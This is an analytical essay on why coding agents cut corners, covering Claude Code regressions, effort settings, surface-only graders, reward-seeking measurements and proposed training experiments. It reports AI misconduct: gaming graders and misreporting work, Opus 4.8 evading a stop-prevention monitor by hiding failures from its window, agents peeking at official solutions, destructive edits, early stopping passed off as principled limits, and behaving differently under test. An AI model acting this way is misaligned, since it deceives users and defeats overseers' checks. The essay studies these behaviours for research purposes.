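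The second was the fault that discarded the model's earlier reasoning. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted earlier reasoning on every later turn of that session, so the agent kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.

The third change was an instruction about length. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so on 16 April Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests then found a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

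One possible reason a limit on text would make an agent's work worse is that agents use this text to interpret what their tools return. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports that when reasoning was switched on, agents did less of this interpretation in their visible text, apparently because it had moved into the reasoning. If Claude skips its reasoning on a turn, a 25-word limit might leave it little room to work out what a result means. This is a guess, since Anthropic offers no such explanation.

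### Whether the audit and the postmortem match

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that the postmortem doesn't verify every claim in the audit, but finds that the symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes. It is right about the symptoms, but the dates match those causes poorly.

| Week beginning | File reads per edit | Change during the week |
|---|---|---|
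| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Opus 4.6 and adaptive thinking |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort lowered |
| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Reasoning fault introduced |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

Of Anthropic's three causes, only the lower default effort setting could have contributed to the audit's main figures. The reasoning fault began on 26 March, after the period with 2.0 reads per edit and the last recorded intervention by Vanik's script. The logs end on 1 April, so the 25-word instruction can't have affected them.

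Even the lower default cannot explain the early part of the decline. The number of reads per edit roughly halved between the week of 2 February and the week of 23 February, before Anthropic lowered the default, and roughly halved again by the week of 16 March.

The second drop also looks too large for a change of one effort level. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) tested Opus 4.8 in Claude Code at four effort levels on 110 programming tasks. Dividing the share of actions that read files by the share that changed them gives 1.40 reads per change at high effort, 1.35 at medium and 1.17 at low. Opus 4.6 may have been more sensitive to the setting, and Vanik's projects were much larger than benchmark tasks. Still, reads per change fell by only 4% from high to medium effort on the benchmark, compared with almost half in the logs.

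The estimated length of the reasoning doesn't fit the lower default either. It was about 560 characters in the first five days of March and about 600 after 12 March, so it didn't fall when the default did. The lower setting might have produced more turns with no reasoning, which this estimate would miss.

Another possible cause of the February decline is the release of Opus 4.6 on 9 February, which also introduced adaptive thinking. If the sessions switched to the new model then, much of the good period came from an older model with different weights. In that case, the first drop could have come from training, adaptive thinking or both, and the logs aren't enough to tell which.

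Vanik's work also changed, from one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project in February to often more than five, and sometimes more than ten, across ten projects in March. The audit's percentages imply roughly 16,000 tool calls in the good period and 97,000 in the bad one, although each lasted about two weeks. The audit reports that requests grew 80-fold from February to March, which seems too high, since it lists only 1,498 requests for all of February.

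More sessions wouldn't by themselves make an agent read less, but different projects might need a different mix of reading and editing. About a quarter of the March requests came from subagents, some of which did research for other agents. If a subagent read a file and the main agent then edited it, the edit could have counted as one made without reading the file first.

The early figures also rest on less data. The 6.2% rate of unread edits comes from about 1,160 edits, while the 33.7% rate comes from about 14,900. Reads per edit fell from 21.8 in the first week to 6.3 in the next, so ordinary variation between tasks must be large.

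Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the report and ended it with a plea to be given back its ability to think. The report contains small inconsistencies, such as daily counts for the script that add up to 176 instead of 173. Reads and edits are simple to count, so those figures are probably about right. The report's explanation is less reliable because it treats reduced thinking as the cause of nearly every failure, while the logs show only that the two occurred together.

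### Cherny's replies and the turns without reasoning

The audit had linked the decline to Anthropic hiding Claude's reasoning in early March. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News (as bcherny) that this changed only what users could see, not how much the model thought. Anthropic began hiding the reasoning within days of lowering the default effort, so any harm from the lower setting would have seemed to come from the hiding.

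Cherny pointed instead to the introduction of adaptive thinking on 9 February and the lower default effort level, which he dated to 3 March. Adaptive thinking fits the February decline better than anything in the postmortem, but the postmortem doesn't list it as a cause.

In a later reply, bcherny gave some direct evidence against adaptive thinking. A user had supplied five transcripts of poor sessions, and Anthropic confirmed from its records that every request had used high effort. Claude had produced no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, including a version number for a payment service and a list of software packages. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny thought adaptive thinking had given too little reasoning to certain turns, and said Anthropic was investigating.

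Five transcripts from one dissatisfied user can't show how often this happens. They also can't show that the missing reasoning caused the errors, since Claude may skip reasoning in many turns that go well. As a stopgap, Cherny suggested a setting that gives the model a fixed reasoning budget. One user reported a huge improvement, but the user who sent the transcripts soon reported more poor results with the setting on.

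Still, these turns are better candidates for an effort-minimising default than most of what happened at medium effort, because the model guessed at facts it could have looked up even though nobody had told it to economise.

### How agents work at different effort levels

Comparisons that change only the effort level avoid most of the problems with the audit. In Badertdinov and Golubev's tests, the weights, the harness and the tasks stayed the same, and Opus 4.8 took more actions at each higher level:

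| Effort | Actions per run | Share of actions that read files | Share that changed files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 31.3 | 23.2% | 19.9% |
| Medium | 35.5 | 24.3% | 18.0% |
| High | 39.8 | 23.9% | 17.1% |
| Xhigh | 54.4 | 25.2% | 15.4% |

The agent took almost 13 more actions to explore the code or read files at the highest of these levels than at the lowest. The clearest difference came after its last edit to the main code, when it reviewed its changes in 12.7% of runs at low effort and 66.8% at xhigh. The number of steps after its last productive action didn't grow, so the extra work wasn't just aimless activity at the end of a run.

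Sun and colleagues found more checking at higher effort in other models too. They used a language model to label the steps agents took on two programming benchmarks. On one benchmark, all eight models checked their work more at their highest effort level than at their lowest, whether they solved the task at both levels or failed it at both. On the other, Claude Sonnet 5 went from 6.6 checking steps to 12.3 on tasks it solved at both levels.

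Some of the extra work was of doubtful value. In one benchmark, the code history contained the official solutions, and GPT-5.6 Sol looked at them in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. In another case, GLM-5.2 passed at lower effort, while at maximum effort it checked more but also rewrote a project's history and deleted something it was supposed to keep.

On a set of 89 terminal tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five at xhigh effort that it had failed at high, and failed eight that it had solved at high. This is poor evidence that more effort harms the work, because each task ran only once per level, and repeated runs on a different benchmark showed such reversals about as often as chance would produce them.

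Turning reasoning off doesn't always reduce the work a model does, either. On tasks it solved at every effort level, GPT-5.6 Luna made an average of 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort.

Test scores alone can miss these differences. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Opus 5 got full marks on two large programming tasks at all five effort levels, although on one of them the highest level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest. Since the model already had full marks at its default level, more effort couldn't raise its scores, and the scores couldn't show whether it had checked its work more carefully.

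More effort doesn't improve every kind of diligence. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini on reports of bugs that didn't exist, where the right response was to leave the code alone. The model did so 61.5% of the time at low effort and 65.8% at the highest level, a difference smaller than the margin of error. Changing the prompt had a larger effect. The model evidently needed an indication that making no change was acceptable, which more reasoning did little to provide.

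These studies show that agents usually read and check more at higher effort, but not what share of the necessary work they complete at each level. None of them compared the agent's actions with a list of what the task required, as Smyth and colleagues did for their file reviews.

### What the setting leaves to training

Opus 4.8 behaved so differently with the same weights that a user can't infer from careless work alone that training made the model careless. The product's settings or instructions may have called for less effort. Under the working test for an effort-minimising default, work skipped at medium effort or under the 25-word instruction is a doubtful case, because the company has told the model to economise, even if the user doesn't know it.

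But training determines what the model does at each effort level. Lowering the default to medium can reduce checking only if the model has learned to check less at medium. In published methods like DeepSeek's, the model learns this from a length penalty that varies with the effort level, so the setting and the penalty are parts of the same explanation.

It is also hard to find an effort level at which such a model is under no pressure to economise. If a developer leaves the effort setting out of a request, Claude behaves exactly as it does at its default level. How Claude behaves at "high" depends on how Anthropic trained it to respond to that setting, and DeepSeek's training formula still penalises longer reasoning at "max".

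Smyth and colleagues ran their commercial agents at high effort, so a lowered default can't explain why the agents left files untouched in the reviews. Either the training for the "high" setting already favours saving effort on long, repetitive jobs, or something other than the setting makes agents skip files.

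## Rewards that check only the surface: early stopping in Claude Opus 4.8 and other coding agents

An agent can learn to skip work even if nothing in its training favours short runs. If the grader passes incomplete work, effort beyond what it checks earns no extra reward, so even a small drawback or risk makes that effort not worthwhile. This could explain why agents leave files unopened at high effort with most of their context window still free. There is good evidence that training can make models more sensitive to what graders reward. It is less clear that this is why released agents stop early, because the evidence comes mostly from one developer's account, pilot users' complaints and reviews of Claude's training.

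### When extra work earns nothing

Suppose an agent has to review 80 files and fix any faults. The grader's tests cover only 11 of the files, and the agent can guess which. If it works through only those 11, it passes 95% of the time. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, so its average reward is 0.95. If it also works through the other 69 files, its average reward is still 0.95, because no test depends on them.

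An incomplete check gives thorough work no more reward than work that only passes the check, so training favors neither. Apart from random drift, the agent would keep whatever habit it already had. Training would push it toward doing less only if something else made doing less earn a higher reward.

A small risk of error is enough. Suppose that each extra file the agent edits has a 0.1% chance of breaking something the tests do cover. Working through all 80 files then earns

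$$0.95 \times 0.999^{69} \approx 0.89,$$

so stopping after 11 pays better. A mild length penalty or a tight step limit would have the same effect, so incomplete checks and pressure for brevity can work together.

The grader doesn't need to check everything to reverse this. Suppose that in one attempt out of ten it also picks one of the 80 files at random, and gives 0 if the agent hasn't reviewed it properly. Stopping after 11 files now earns

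$$0.95 \times \left(1 - 0.1 \times \tfrac{69}{80}\right) \approx 0.87,$$

which is less than the 0.89 for finishing the job. But such a spot check is harder to build than a set of tests, because somebody has to know what the agent should have found in each file. Human raters who see only the agent's final message can't make that check either.

### Agents that guess the tests

*Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes similar behavior in large coding agents that Fu had been training and evaluating with reinforcement learning. In their reasoning, the agents worked out which tests the evaluation would probably run. They then wrote a couple of easy tests themselves and ended the run as soon as these passed, without covering the edge cases or meeting the real requirement.

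The agents did something similar in office work. They guessed roughly what the user expected and, after very few steps, delivered work that barely met that expectation, although Fu thinks they could have done much better.

Fu's agents did just enough to satisfy the grader they imagined. Fu first took this for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a loophole, but the agents used no loophole. They didn't rewrite tests so that they always passed, copy the expected answers into the code or tamper with the reward. Monitoring catches those tricks relatively easily, but a monitor that looks for cheating would have had nothing to flag here.

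The distinction isn't always clear. Fu also cites an example from DeepMind's MONA, in which an agent has to write a test before the code. It learns to test only that an empty list produces an empty list, and then writes a function that returns an empty list. The test is correct, but the function is useless, and many programmers would call that cheating.

According to Fu, a "crude forced loop" and better fine-tuning examples both help a lot in practice. A forced loop presumably sends the agent back to work when it tries to finish, as Vanik's script did in Claude Code. Fu also recommends changing the training data, reward design and monitoring.

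If a forced loop helps, the agents were able to do more, but that doesn't show why they stopped. The loop would help just as much if they had learned to stop from short demonstrations or a tight step limit. Better fine-tuning examples would, if anything, be a more natural way to fix a habit learned from fine-tuning. Fu acknowledges that the reason for the behaviour is still unclear, and adds that the behaviour tends to get worse as models become larger and more capable.

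A forced loop also needs a way to check whether the work is finished, and an agent may satisfy that check superficially too. In a case Anthropic describes, a second language model was meant to keep Claude Opus 4.8 from stopping too soon. It read the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript and sent Opus 4.8 a message to keep working if it saw evidence of failing tests. Opus 4.8 opened the script that produced the message and decided that some of the failures didn't reflect the quality of its solution. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and printed large amounts of clean output to push the old failures out of the 400 kilobytes. Anthropic calls such behaviour very rare.

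### How OpenAI and Apollo Research measured reward seeking

Fu's explanation requires agents to act on their beliefs about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do this. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They call a model reward-seeking if it adjusts its behaviour to what it thinks the grader rewards.

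Reward seeking is different from reward hacking, and neither implies the other. A model can learn to hack rewards by marking difficult tests as "skip" without thinking about a grader. A reward-seeking model can also behave well, as long as it believes good behaviour earns the reward.

Reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to measure reward seeking, because the model may act on a belief without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues changed the belief instead:

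1. They wrote fictional papers, news articles and textbooks in which graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. In the same documents, another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used comprehensions.

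The difference between the copies is the grader gap. For a feature $f$, a grader $G$ and an opposing authority $D$,

$$\text{grader gap} = \mathrm{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 50%, the gap would be 30 percentage points. A model that sided with OpenAI's leadership would have a negative gap. Setting the grader against another authority matters because a model told only that graders like comprehensions might assume users like them too.

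The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at several points during a reinforcement-learning run that trained only for capabilities, not safety. The grader gap tended to grow during the run. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed small and changed much less. Training apparently made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

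The late version's honesty also depended on what it had learned the grader rewards. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish the task only by using it. The test compared two copies of the model, one that had learned that the grader rewards finishing at all costs and one that had learned that it rewards honesty. The copies behaved similarly early in training but very differently by the end. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report, gave the same result.

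The researchers checked the method on models whose dispositions they already knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to hack its rewards, and that training raised the average gap from 33 points to 86. Similar training changed the gap far less in Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view that this model had learned the hacking less strongly. The researchers also trained models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

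This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model work for the grader instead of the user. It doesn't show that such a model does less work, because writing a comprehension takes no more effort than writing a loop. The honesty tests come closer to showing that, since the model chose between admitting failure and appearing to succeed. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training a developer would add before release, but even the unmodified gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, had a gap of 33 points.

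### Whether agents suspect a test

An agent could cater to a grader in the way Fu describes only if it suspected that somebody was grading it. Fu cites an agent that Cursor observed on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The agent couldn't reproduce a bug from 2019 because its copy of the software already contained the fix. It concluded that the task was probably a test and searched for the existing fix instead of working one out. The suspicion seems to have changed how the agent worked, although a programmer in that position might also look for an existing fix.

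Other figures Fu cites fit the explanation less well. In a capabilities-focused training run at OpenAI, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, which are much more like coding tasks, the share stayed at zero. In conversations typical of ordinary use, GPT-5 believed it might be under evaluation about 10% of the time, and GPT-5.1 about 4%.

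A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so, and even when it does say so, its reasoning can be hard to interpret. OpenAI found that by the end of such training, it was sometimes difficult to tell whether the model thought it was being tested. The model could also correctly recognise a test but be wrong about what the test rewards.

But an agent can learn to stop early from incomplete checks even if it never thinks about a grader. If short attempts pass and long ones sometimes go wrong, reinforcement learning makes the short ones more likely. This explanation is simpler than Fu's and would also apply in ordinary use, where agents rarely seem to suspect a test. It is also harder to confirm, because the agent's reasoning would contain no sign of it.

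### Reasoning about graders in Claude's training

Anthropic used another Claude model to search several hundred thousand of Opus 4.8's training transcripts for reasoning about graders. In roughly 0.1% of episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. For example, it chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch.

In one case, an early version of the model had to put a promotional post into a company's scheduling tool. The user wanted a hashtag in the signature, not in the post itself. While considering whether to add the signature by hand, the model listed what "the grader probably checks", although there was no mention of a grader in the task. It also noted that nobody had said the post must contain the signature.

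Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In about 5% of sampled episodes, Anthropic found signs of a grader in that activity although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. In 0.5% of all sampled episodes, the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to game the grader, but some of those prompts did mention grading. Anthropic isn't fully confident in the classifier behind these figures.

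The main objection is that none of this may persist in the released Opus 4.8. The written examples come from relatively early in training, and Anthropic saw no clear instances of similar reasoning in the released model. It also reports that the trend didn't lead to more unwanted behaviour. However, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic asked to review a draft of these findings, pointed out that no evaluation specifically tests for gaming of the training process. It also recommended confirming that someone had checked the released version across the relevant kinds of task. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and agreed that better measurements would be desirable.

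The Opus 5 card has a few examples closer to low effort. Anthropic reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of the model's training. Sometimes Opus 5 tried to satisfy the grading criteria it had inferred instead of doing the task, and sometimes it submitted programs without running them. In one case its reasoning was "Check sample 1 quickly mentally: trust."

In another example, an early version of Opus 5 was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both and note the overlap. At that point, Anthropic's tool translated the model's internal activity as "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care". The model then reported the inflated total without the note. If the translation is right, the model left out a small piece of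 work because it expected nobody to check.

Models can also reason about graders outside training. In one such case, a nearly finished version of Opus 5 used a forbidden command to fetch a web page, and its internal activity suggested that it was considering how a grader would see this. Still, in Anthropic's automated audit, Opus 5 reasoned about how to please a grader significantly less often than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5.

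Opus 5 also did too much in training, frequently adding fixes, tests and new files that the user hadn't requested, especially in coding tasks. This explanation doesn't easily account for that. If the grader ignored such extras and each carried some risk of error, training should have discouraged them. Perhaps they sometimes raised the reward, since an extra fix may satisfy a hidden test. If so, incomplete checks could produce too much work in some tasks and too little in others, depending on what each grader checks.

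### The "lazy investigation" tests

Anthropic has tested whether some of its models skip investigation. For the Opus 4.8 card, it built small, deliberately misleading programs. For example, one function might silently cap a value that another function passes to it. Claude has to work out the resulting value for a given input to the outer function. The obvious answer is the input itself, and Claude can discover the cap only by following the code through several files.

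Opus 4.7 gave a wrong answer 25% of the time. Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model to make no mistakes. It also scored almost perfectly on a related test, in which the user quotes a slightly wrong command from a colleague and Claude should check it with the tools provided.

The score measures effort only indirectly because it counts wrong answers, not the files Claude opened. A model could pass by guessing correctly, or fail by misreading a line after tracing all the code. Anthropic warns that its diligence tests are relatively simple "toy" evaluations. They are also short, so they are less predictive of the long tasks where Claude is most likely to cut corners.

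Pilot users gave less favorable reports, complaining that Opus 4.8 stopped early. Anthropic says that some of their feedback disagrees with its measurements, but that none of it contradicts the overall picture. Mythos Preview's review highlighted a pattern that had been prominent inside the company, in which Opus 4.8 would stop early and present this as a principled limitation. There was also reported evidence from the model's internal activity that it was aware of the shortcut, but Anthropic published no details, so it is hard to know how much weight this evidence deserves.

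Anthropic gives five examples of Opus 4.8 falling short of a human researcher, and labels two of them "cheap verification skipped".

The Opus 5 card also has a different "lazy investigation" test, so the results aren't comparable. Claude has to work out from confusing evidence why a computing job is failing. A careless investigator would take a demonstrably healthy machine out of service. Opus 5 reached the right conclusion on every problem.

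In every problem on this test, the right decision is to leave the machine alone, so an agent that read nothing and did nothing would also get full marks. Anthropic acknowledges part of this weakness when it explains that Opus 4.7 scored higher than Mythos 5 because it was more hesitant to act, not more thorough.

External pilot users of Opus 5 complained that it did less than they asked, for instance by not investigating enough or not completing all their instructions. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, Opus 5 usually left files untouched, which supports these complaints. A perfect score on a short investigation is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform on a job with hundreds of files.

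### Test results when the model suspects a test

A model may also work harder in a test than in ordinary use. Anthropic investigated this by weakening the internal activity associated with being tested in an earlier version of Opus 4.8. The model then deceived and left out important information more often in simulated scenarios. Anthropic tentatively concludes that awareness of a test may make the model modestly more honest and thorough.

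This evidence is weak because the intervention also made the model's writing worse. Weakening activity unrelated to testing had a similar effect, though usually a smaller one.

Anthropic's result seems to conflict with Fu's account, in which an agent does less work when it suspects a shallow test. Both could be true if the effect depends on what the model thinks is being tested. A model may take more care when it suspects a test of honesty, but when it expects a few unit tests, it may stop once it thinks they will pass, as a reward-seeking model would.

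### Results for later Claude models

Later Claude models may be more diligent, but Anthropic has published few comparable results. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi quotes one Anthropic employee, Boris Cherny, whose impression was that the company's new model, Fable 5, was unusually methodical. Cherny said that when he asked it to debug something, it took measurements, added logs and confirmed that the fix worked before finishing, though nothing in Claude Code's prompts told it to.

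Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, is less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has finished a task. This result is about honest reporting rather than effort. The contents of the model's system card include a section on reasoning about graders but no "lazy investigation" test.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were both more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they might be in an evaluation. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use. If these models do well on a diligence test, it may be because they recognised it as a test.

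### Fallback code

Incomplete checks might also explain why coding agents add fallbacks, a habit that looks like extra work. In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, Goedecke complains that Claude Code, Codex and Copilot keep adding simpler methods that take over when the main one fails. Goedecke asked Codex to group a wiki's pages by topic. For such a task, an agent will typically write a proper clustering algorithm and then add a fallback, such as sorting the page names alphabetically. A user who doesn't read the code may never learn which method produced the result.

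Goedecke's "best guess" is that this is a by-product of reinforcement learning, because code with a fallback is more likely to succeed. That fits a grader that checks only whether a program runs and returns something. The agent is then rewarded for the fallback even if it never got the clustering to work.

But Goedecke offers no experiment to support this conjecture. Goedecke also allows that the products' hidden instructions could be responsible, or that the developers may have chosen this behaviour deliberately. The models may also have learned it in pretraining, since programmers often write code meant to keep running when something fails.

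## How the explanations differ in what they predict, and how to test each

An agent that stops after 11 of 80 files looks the same whichever explanation is right. But the explanations make different predictions about when the habit appears during training and what strengthens or removes it.

| Explanation | When the habit should appear | What should strengthen it | What should remove it | What would count against it |
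|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length habits from data | After pretraining or fine-tuning, before any reward | Demonstrations of short jobs | Complete demonstrations of long jobs | Copies tuned on short and long jobs cover equally many files |
| Raters prefer brevity | After preference training | Raters who see only the final report | Raters who see the log, or a reward with the length effect removed | Raters pick the longer report when the work is equally complete |
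| Length or token-cost penalty | During reinforcement learning | A stronger penalty | Further training without the penalty | Tokens fall as the penalty rises, but coverage doesn't |
| Short episodes | During reinforcement learning, once many rollouts hit the limit | A tighter limit | Further training with a higher limit | Agents trained with tight and generous limits quit equally often with steps left |
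| Effort setting | Only in the product, with the weights unchanged | A lower level | A higher level | Required files stay unopened at the highest level |
| Rewards that check only the surface | During reinforcement learning | A weaker checker, plus any small cost of working | A checker that covers every required item | A strict checker leaves coverage unchanged |

Anyone with copies of an open model saved after each training stage can test the predictions in the second column. If the copy from before reinforcement learning already skips files, then penalties, step limits and graders can't be the only causes. Those three all act during reinforcement learning, so comparing copies can't separate their effects, and an experimenter has to change them one at a time. A result in the last column counts against an explanation only for the model tested, since another model may skip work for a different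 reason.

### A measure of completeness

All the experiments need an outcome measure that doesn't depend on length. Before any run, the experimenter lists the items that the task requires, such as the files the user asked the agent to review. Completeness is then

$$C = \frac{\text{required files opened}}{\text{required files}}.$$

Russell's agent scores 11/80, or 0.14. A stricter score would count a file only if the agent read the relevant lines, as Smyth and colleagues did when they checked which defects an agent could have seen.

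The tasks should include some where most files are irrelevant, such as finding where a program sets a certain variable. An agent that opens only the files that mention the variable scores 1, so skipping irrelevant files doesn't count as low effort.

Tests should record token counts separately from effort. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that suggests search queries, notes that a short attempt may reflect either an obvious request or a guess made without using the input. Rewarding a fixed target length doesn't help, because the model can reach that length by repeating itself.

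Dividing completeness by tokens would again favor agents that quit early. An agent that opens 11 of the 80 files and quits after 5,000 tokens would score 0.0275 per thousand tokens, while one that opens all 80 in 50,000 tokens would score 0.02.

The count should come from the tool log instead of the agent's report or a reviewer's impression. Redwood Research reports that agents' write-ups sometimes mislead AI reviewers into thinking the agents achieved something they didn't, occasionally even when the reviewers were told to look for that exact kind of cheating. Reviewers' scores could also correlate surprisingly poorly with actual progress.

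The log should also record why each run ended, since an agent that runs out of turns hasn't chosen to stop. To distinguish the two cases, *SynthDCB* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate devices, replayed 83 runs that had hit the turn limit and let them continue to a maximum of 50 turns. Compared with a 20-turn limit, this raised the share of goals achieved by 14.7 percentage points for Gemini, 3.1 for DeepSeek and 0.13 for each GPT model. The limit therefore caused some of Gemini's unfinished work.

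Agents on the same benchmark also had the opposite habit of often continuing after they had done enough to achieve the goals. When the researchers stopped agents at turn 10 and checked whether the actions so far eventually achieved the goals, success was 19.0 to 44.8 points higher than when they counted only runs the agents had ended themselves by then.

### An experiment for each explanation

To test length habits, an experimenter could fine-tune one copy of an open model on 4,000 reviews of ten files each and another on 500 reviews of 80 files each. Both copies would learn from 40,000 file reviews, and all the demonstrations would have proper endings. The experimenter would then ask each copy to review 80 new files and allow far more steps than the job needs. If the first copy stops sooner, the experimenter would tell it to continue. If it then finishes the job, it was able to finish when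 it stopped.

This would fix a weakness in the closest existing experiment. Dang and colleagues cut the same demonstrations at four lengths, so the amount of training text increased along with the length of the demonstrations. Training took about 10 hours at the shortest cut-off and 51 at the longest, on four H100 graphics processors, so a university lab could run this kind of test.

Testing the rater explanation requires pairs of reports on equally complete work, so that completeness can't explain a preference for one report. The experimenter would add some pairs that differ in completeness and fit a reward model of the form

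$$P(\text{first report wins}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta C + \rho\,\Delta\mathrm{len}\big).$$

Suppose the reward rises by 0.02 for each percentage point of completeness (β = 0.02) and falls by 0.1 for each 100 words (ρ = −0.1). A review of all 80 files gains 1.7 points over a review of 11 and loses 0.5 if its report is 500 words longer, so it still scores higher. If raters can't see which files the agent opened, β may be close to zero, and the shorter report would then score higher. The experimenter would train one agent on this reward and another on the same reward with ρ set to zero. If both agents opened equally many files, the rater explanation would fail for that model, even if raters did like short reports.

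To test the length penalty, one could train four copies of the model for the same number of updates, with α set to 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The copy trained at zero is the control, rather than the original model. If the penalty causes low effort, completeness should fall with each increase in α. If it has no effect, the four copies would land in that order by chance only one time in 24, so a steady decline is more convincing than a difference between two copies.

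A step limit creates a different incentive from a penalty. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) describes training in which a model answers several problems within a shared token budget and is rewarded for the fraction it gets right. Suppose four problems share 8,000 tokens. If the answers need 6,000, another 1,000 tokens of reasoning doesn't lower the reward. If they need 7,500, the extra reasoning leaves the last problem unfinished, which lowers the expected reward by 0.2 if the model would have solved that problem 80% of the time. A penalty of 0.0001 per token would lower the reward by 0.1 in both cases.

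An agent trained with a penalty should skip files even on small jobs, while an agent trained only with a limit should skip them mainly on jobs that come close to the limit. The difference may be less clear in practice, because the model Liu and colleagues trained with a 4,000-token cut-off settled at outputs about half that long.

An experimenter could test the step-limit explanation by training copies of a model with different step limits and giving them all the same generous limit at test time. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* did this for mathematics and also ran a version in which each model's test limit matched its training limit. The trends were the same in both versions, so the test limit wasn't causing them. The training limits should include some below and some above the point where longer episodes stop helping. Zhang and colleagues found that this point depends on the task.

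Some developers already train agents with tighter limits than they use in testing. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) allows a coding agent 60 turns and 64,000 tokens of context in training, then 150 turns and 128,000 tokens in evaluation. The larger budget is meant to leave the agent room to read, verify and submit its work. An experiment could measure whether an agent trained under the 60-turn limit uses that extra room.

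The test's turn limit has to be generous because a tight one can hide the effects of training. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared agents before and after reinforcement learning under different turn limits. The trained agents' advantage grew with more turns and shrank with fewer, and on certain tasks it reversed, even where the tasks could still be solved within the limit.

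Overall success is also a poor measure here, because long turn limits can themselves hurt performance. *Long-MDR* (2026) trained research agents, and its run with a fixed limit of 75 turns at first did about as well as a 25-turn run, then got worse. A better measure is how often an agent stops on its own with required files unopened and plenty of steps left.

The effort setting is the easiest explanation to test because the test requires no model training. The experimenter runs the same jobs at every effort level with the same model, harness and instructions, in random order so that a change to the service doesn't affect only one level. If completeness is still well below 1 at the highest level, the setting can't be the whole explanation.

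To test the surface-only reward explanation, researchers could train two copies of an agent on the same 80-file jobs, one with tests that cover 11 files and the other with tests that cover all 80. More attempts would fail the 80-file tests, which changes how much the agent learns from each batch. To control for this, a third copy could train with the 11-file tests, with enough additional attempts failed at random to match the pass rate under the 80-file tests. If the copy trained with the 80-file tests opens more files on new jobs than both of the others, the difference comes from what the tests check.

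### Varying penalty, limit and checker together

Training recipes often combine these causes. *FrogNano* (2026) trains a coding agent with a penalty on successful runs that use more than a set number of tokens. A run that solves the task but hits a limit earns 0.5 instead of 1. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) penalizes answers that come close to the maximum length, reduces the penalty for correct answers to hard problems, and applies it in full to answers that are cut off at the maximum. If either model skipped work, we couldn't tell from its training recipe alone whether the penalty or the limit was responsible.

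Even a study that varies only one factor has to fix the others at some value. In their larger experiment on step limits, Shen and colleagues used a language model to judge which attempts had succeeded, and its judgments agreed with WebArena's own evaluator 88.9% of the time. A stricter checker might have led to different results.

A crossed design trains a separate copy of the model under each combination of factors. Two penalties (none and moderate), two step limits (100 and 400) and two checkers (lax and strict) give eight combinations. The 100-step limit must still allow a full review, or every attempt under it would fail the strict checker and GRPO would have nothing to learn from.

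Suppose that the copies averaged the following completeness across the two limits (the numbers are invented):

| | No penalty | Penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict checker | 95% | 93% | −2 points |
| Lax checker | 90% | 60% | −30 points |

The interaction is the difference between the two changes:

$$I = (60-90) - (93-95) = -28 \text{ points}.$$

Here the penalty greatly reduces completeness only when the checker misses skipped work, so a developer could keep the penalty and improve the checker. The penalty's average effect, −16 points, doesn't describe its effect under either checker. If completeness had instead fallen by 16 points under both checkers, the interaction would be zero, and a better checker wouldn't reduce the loss.

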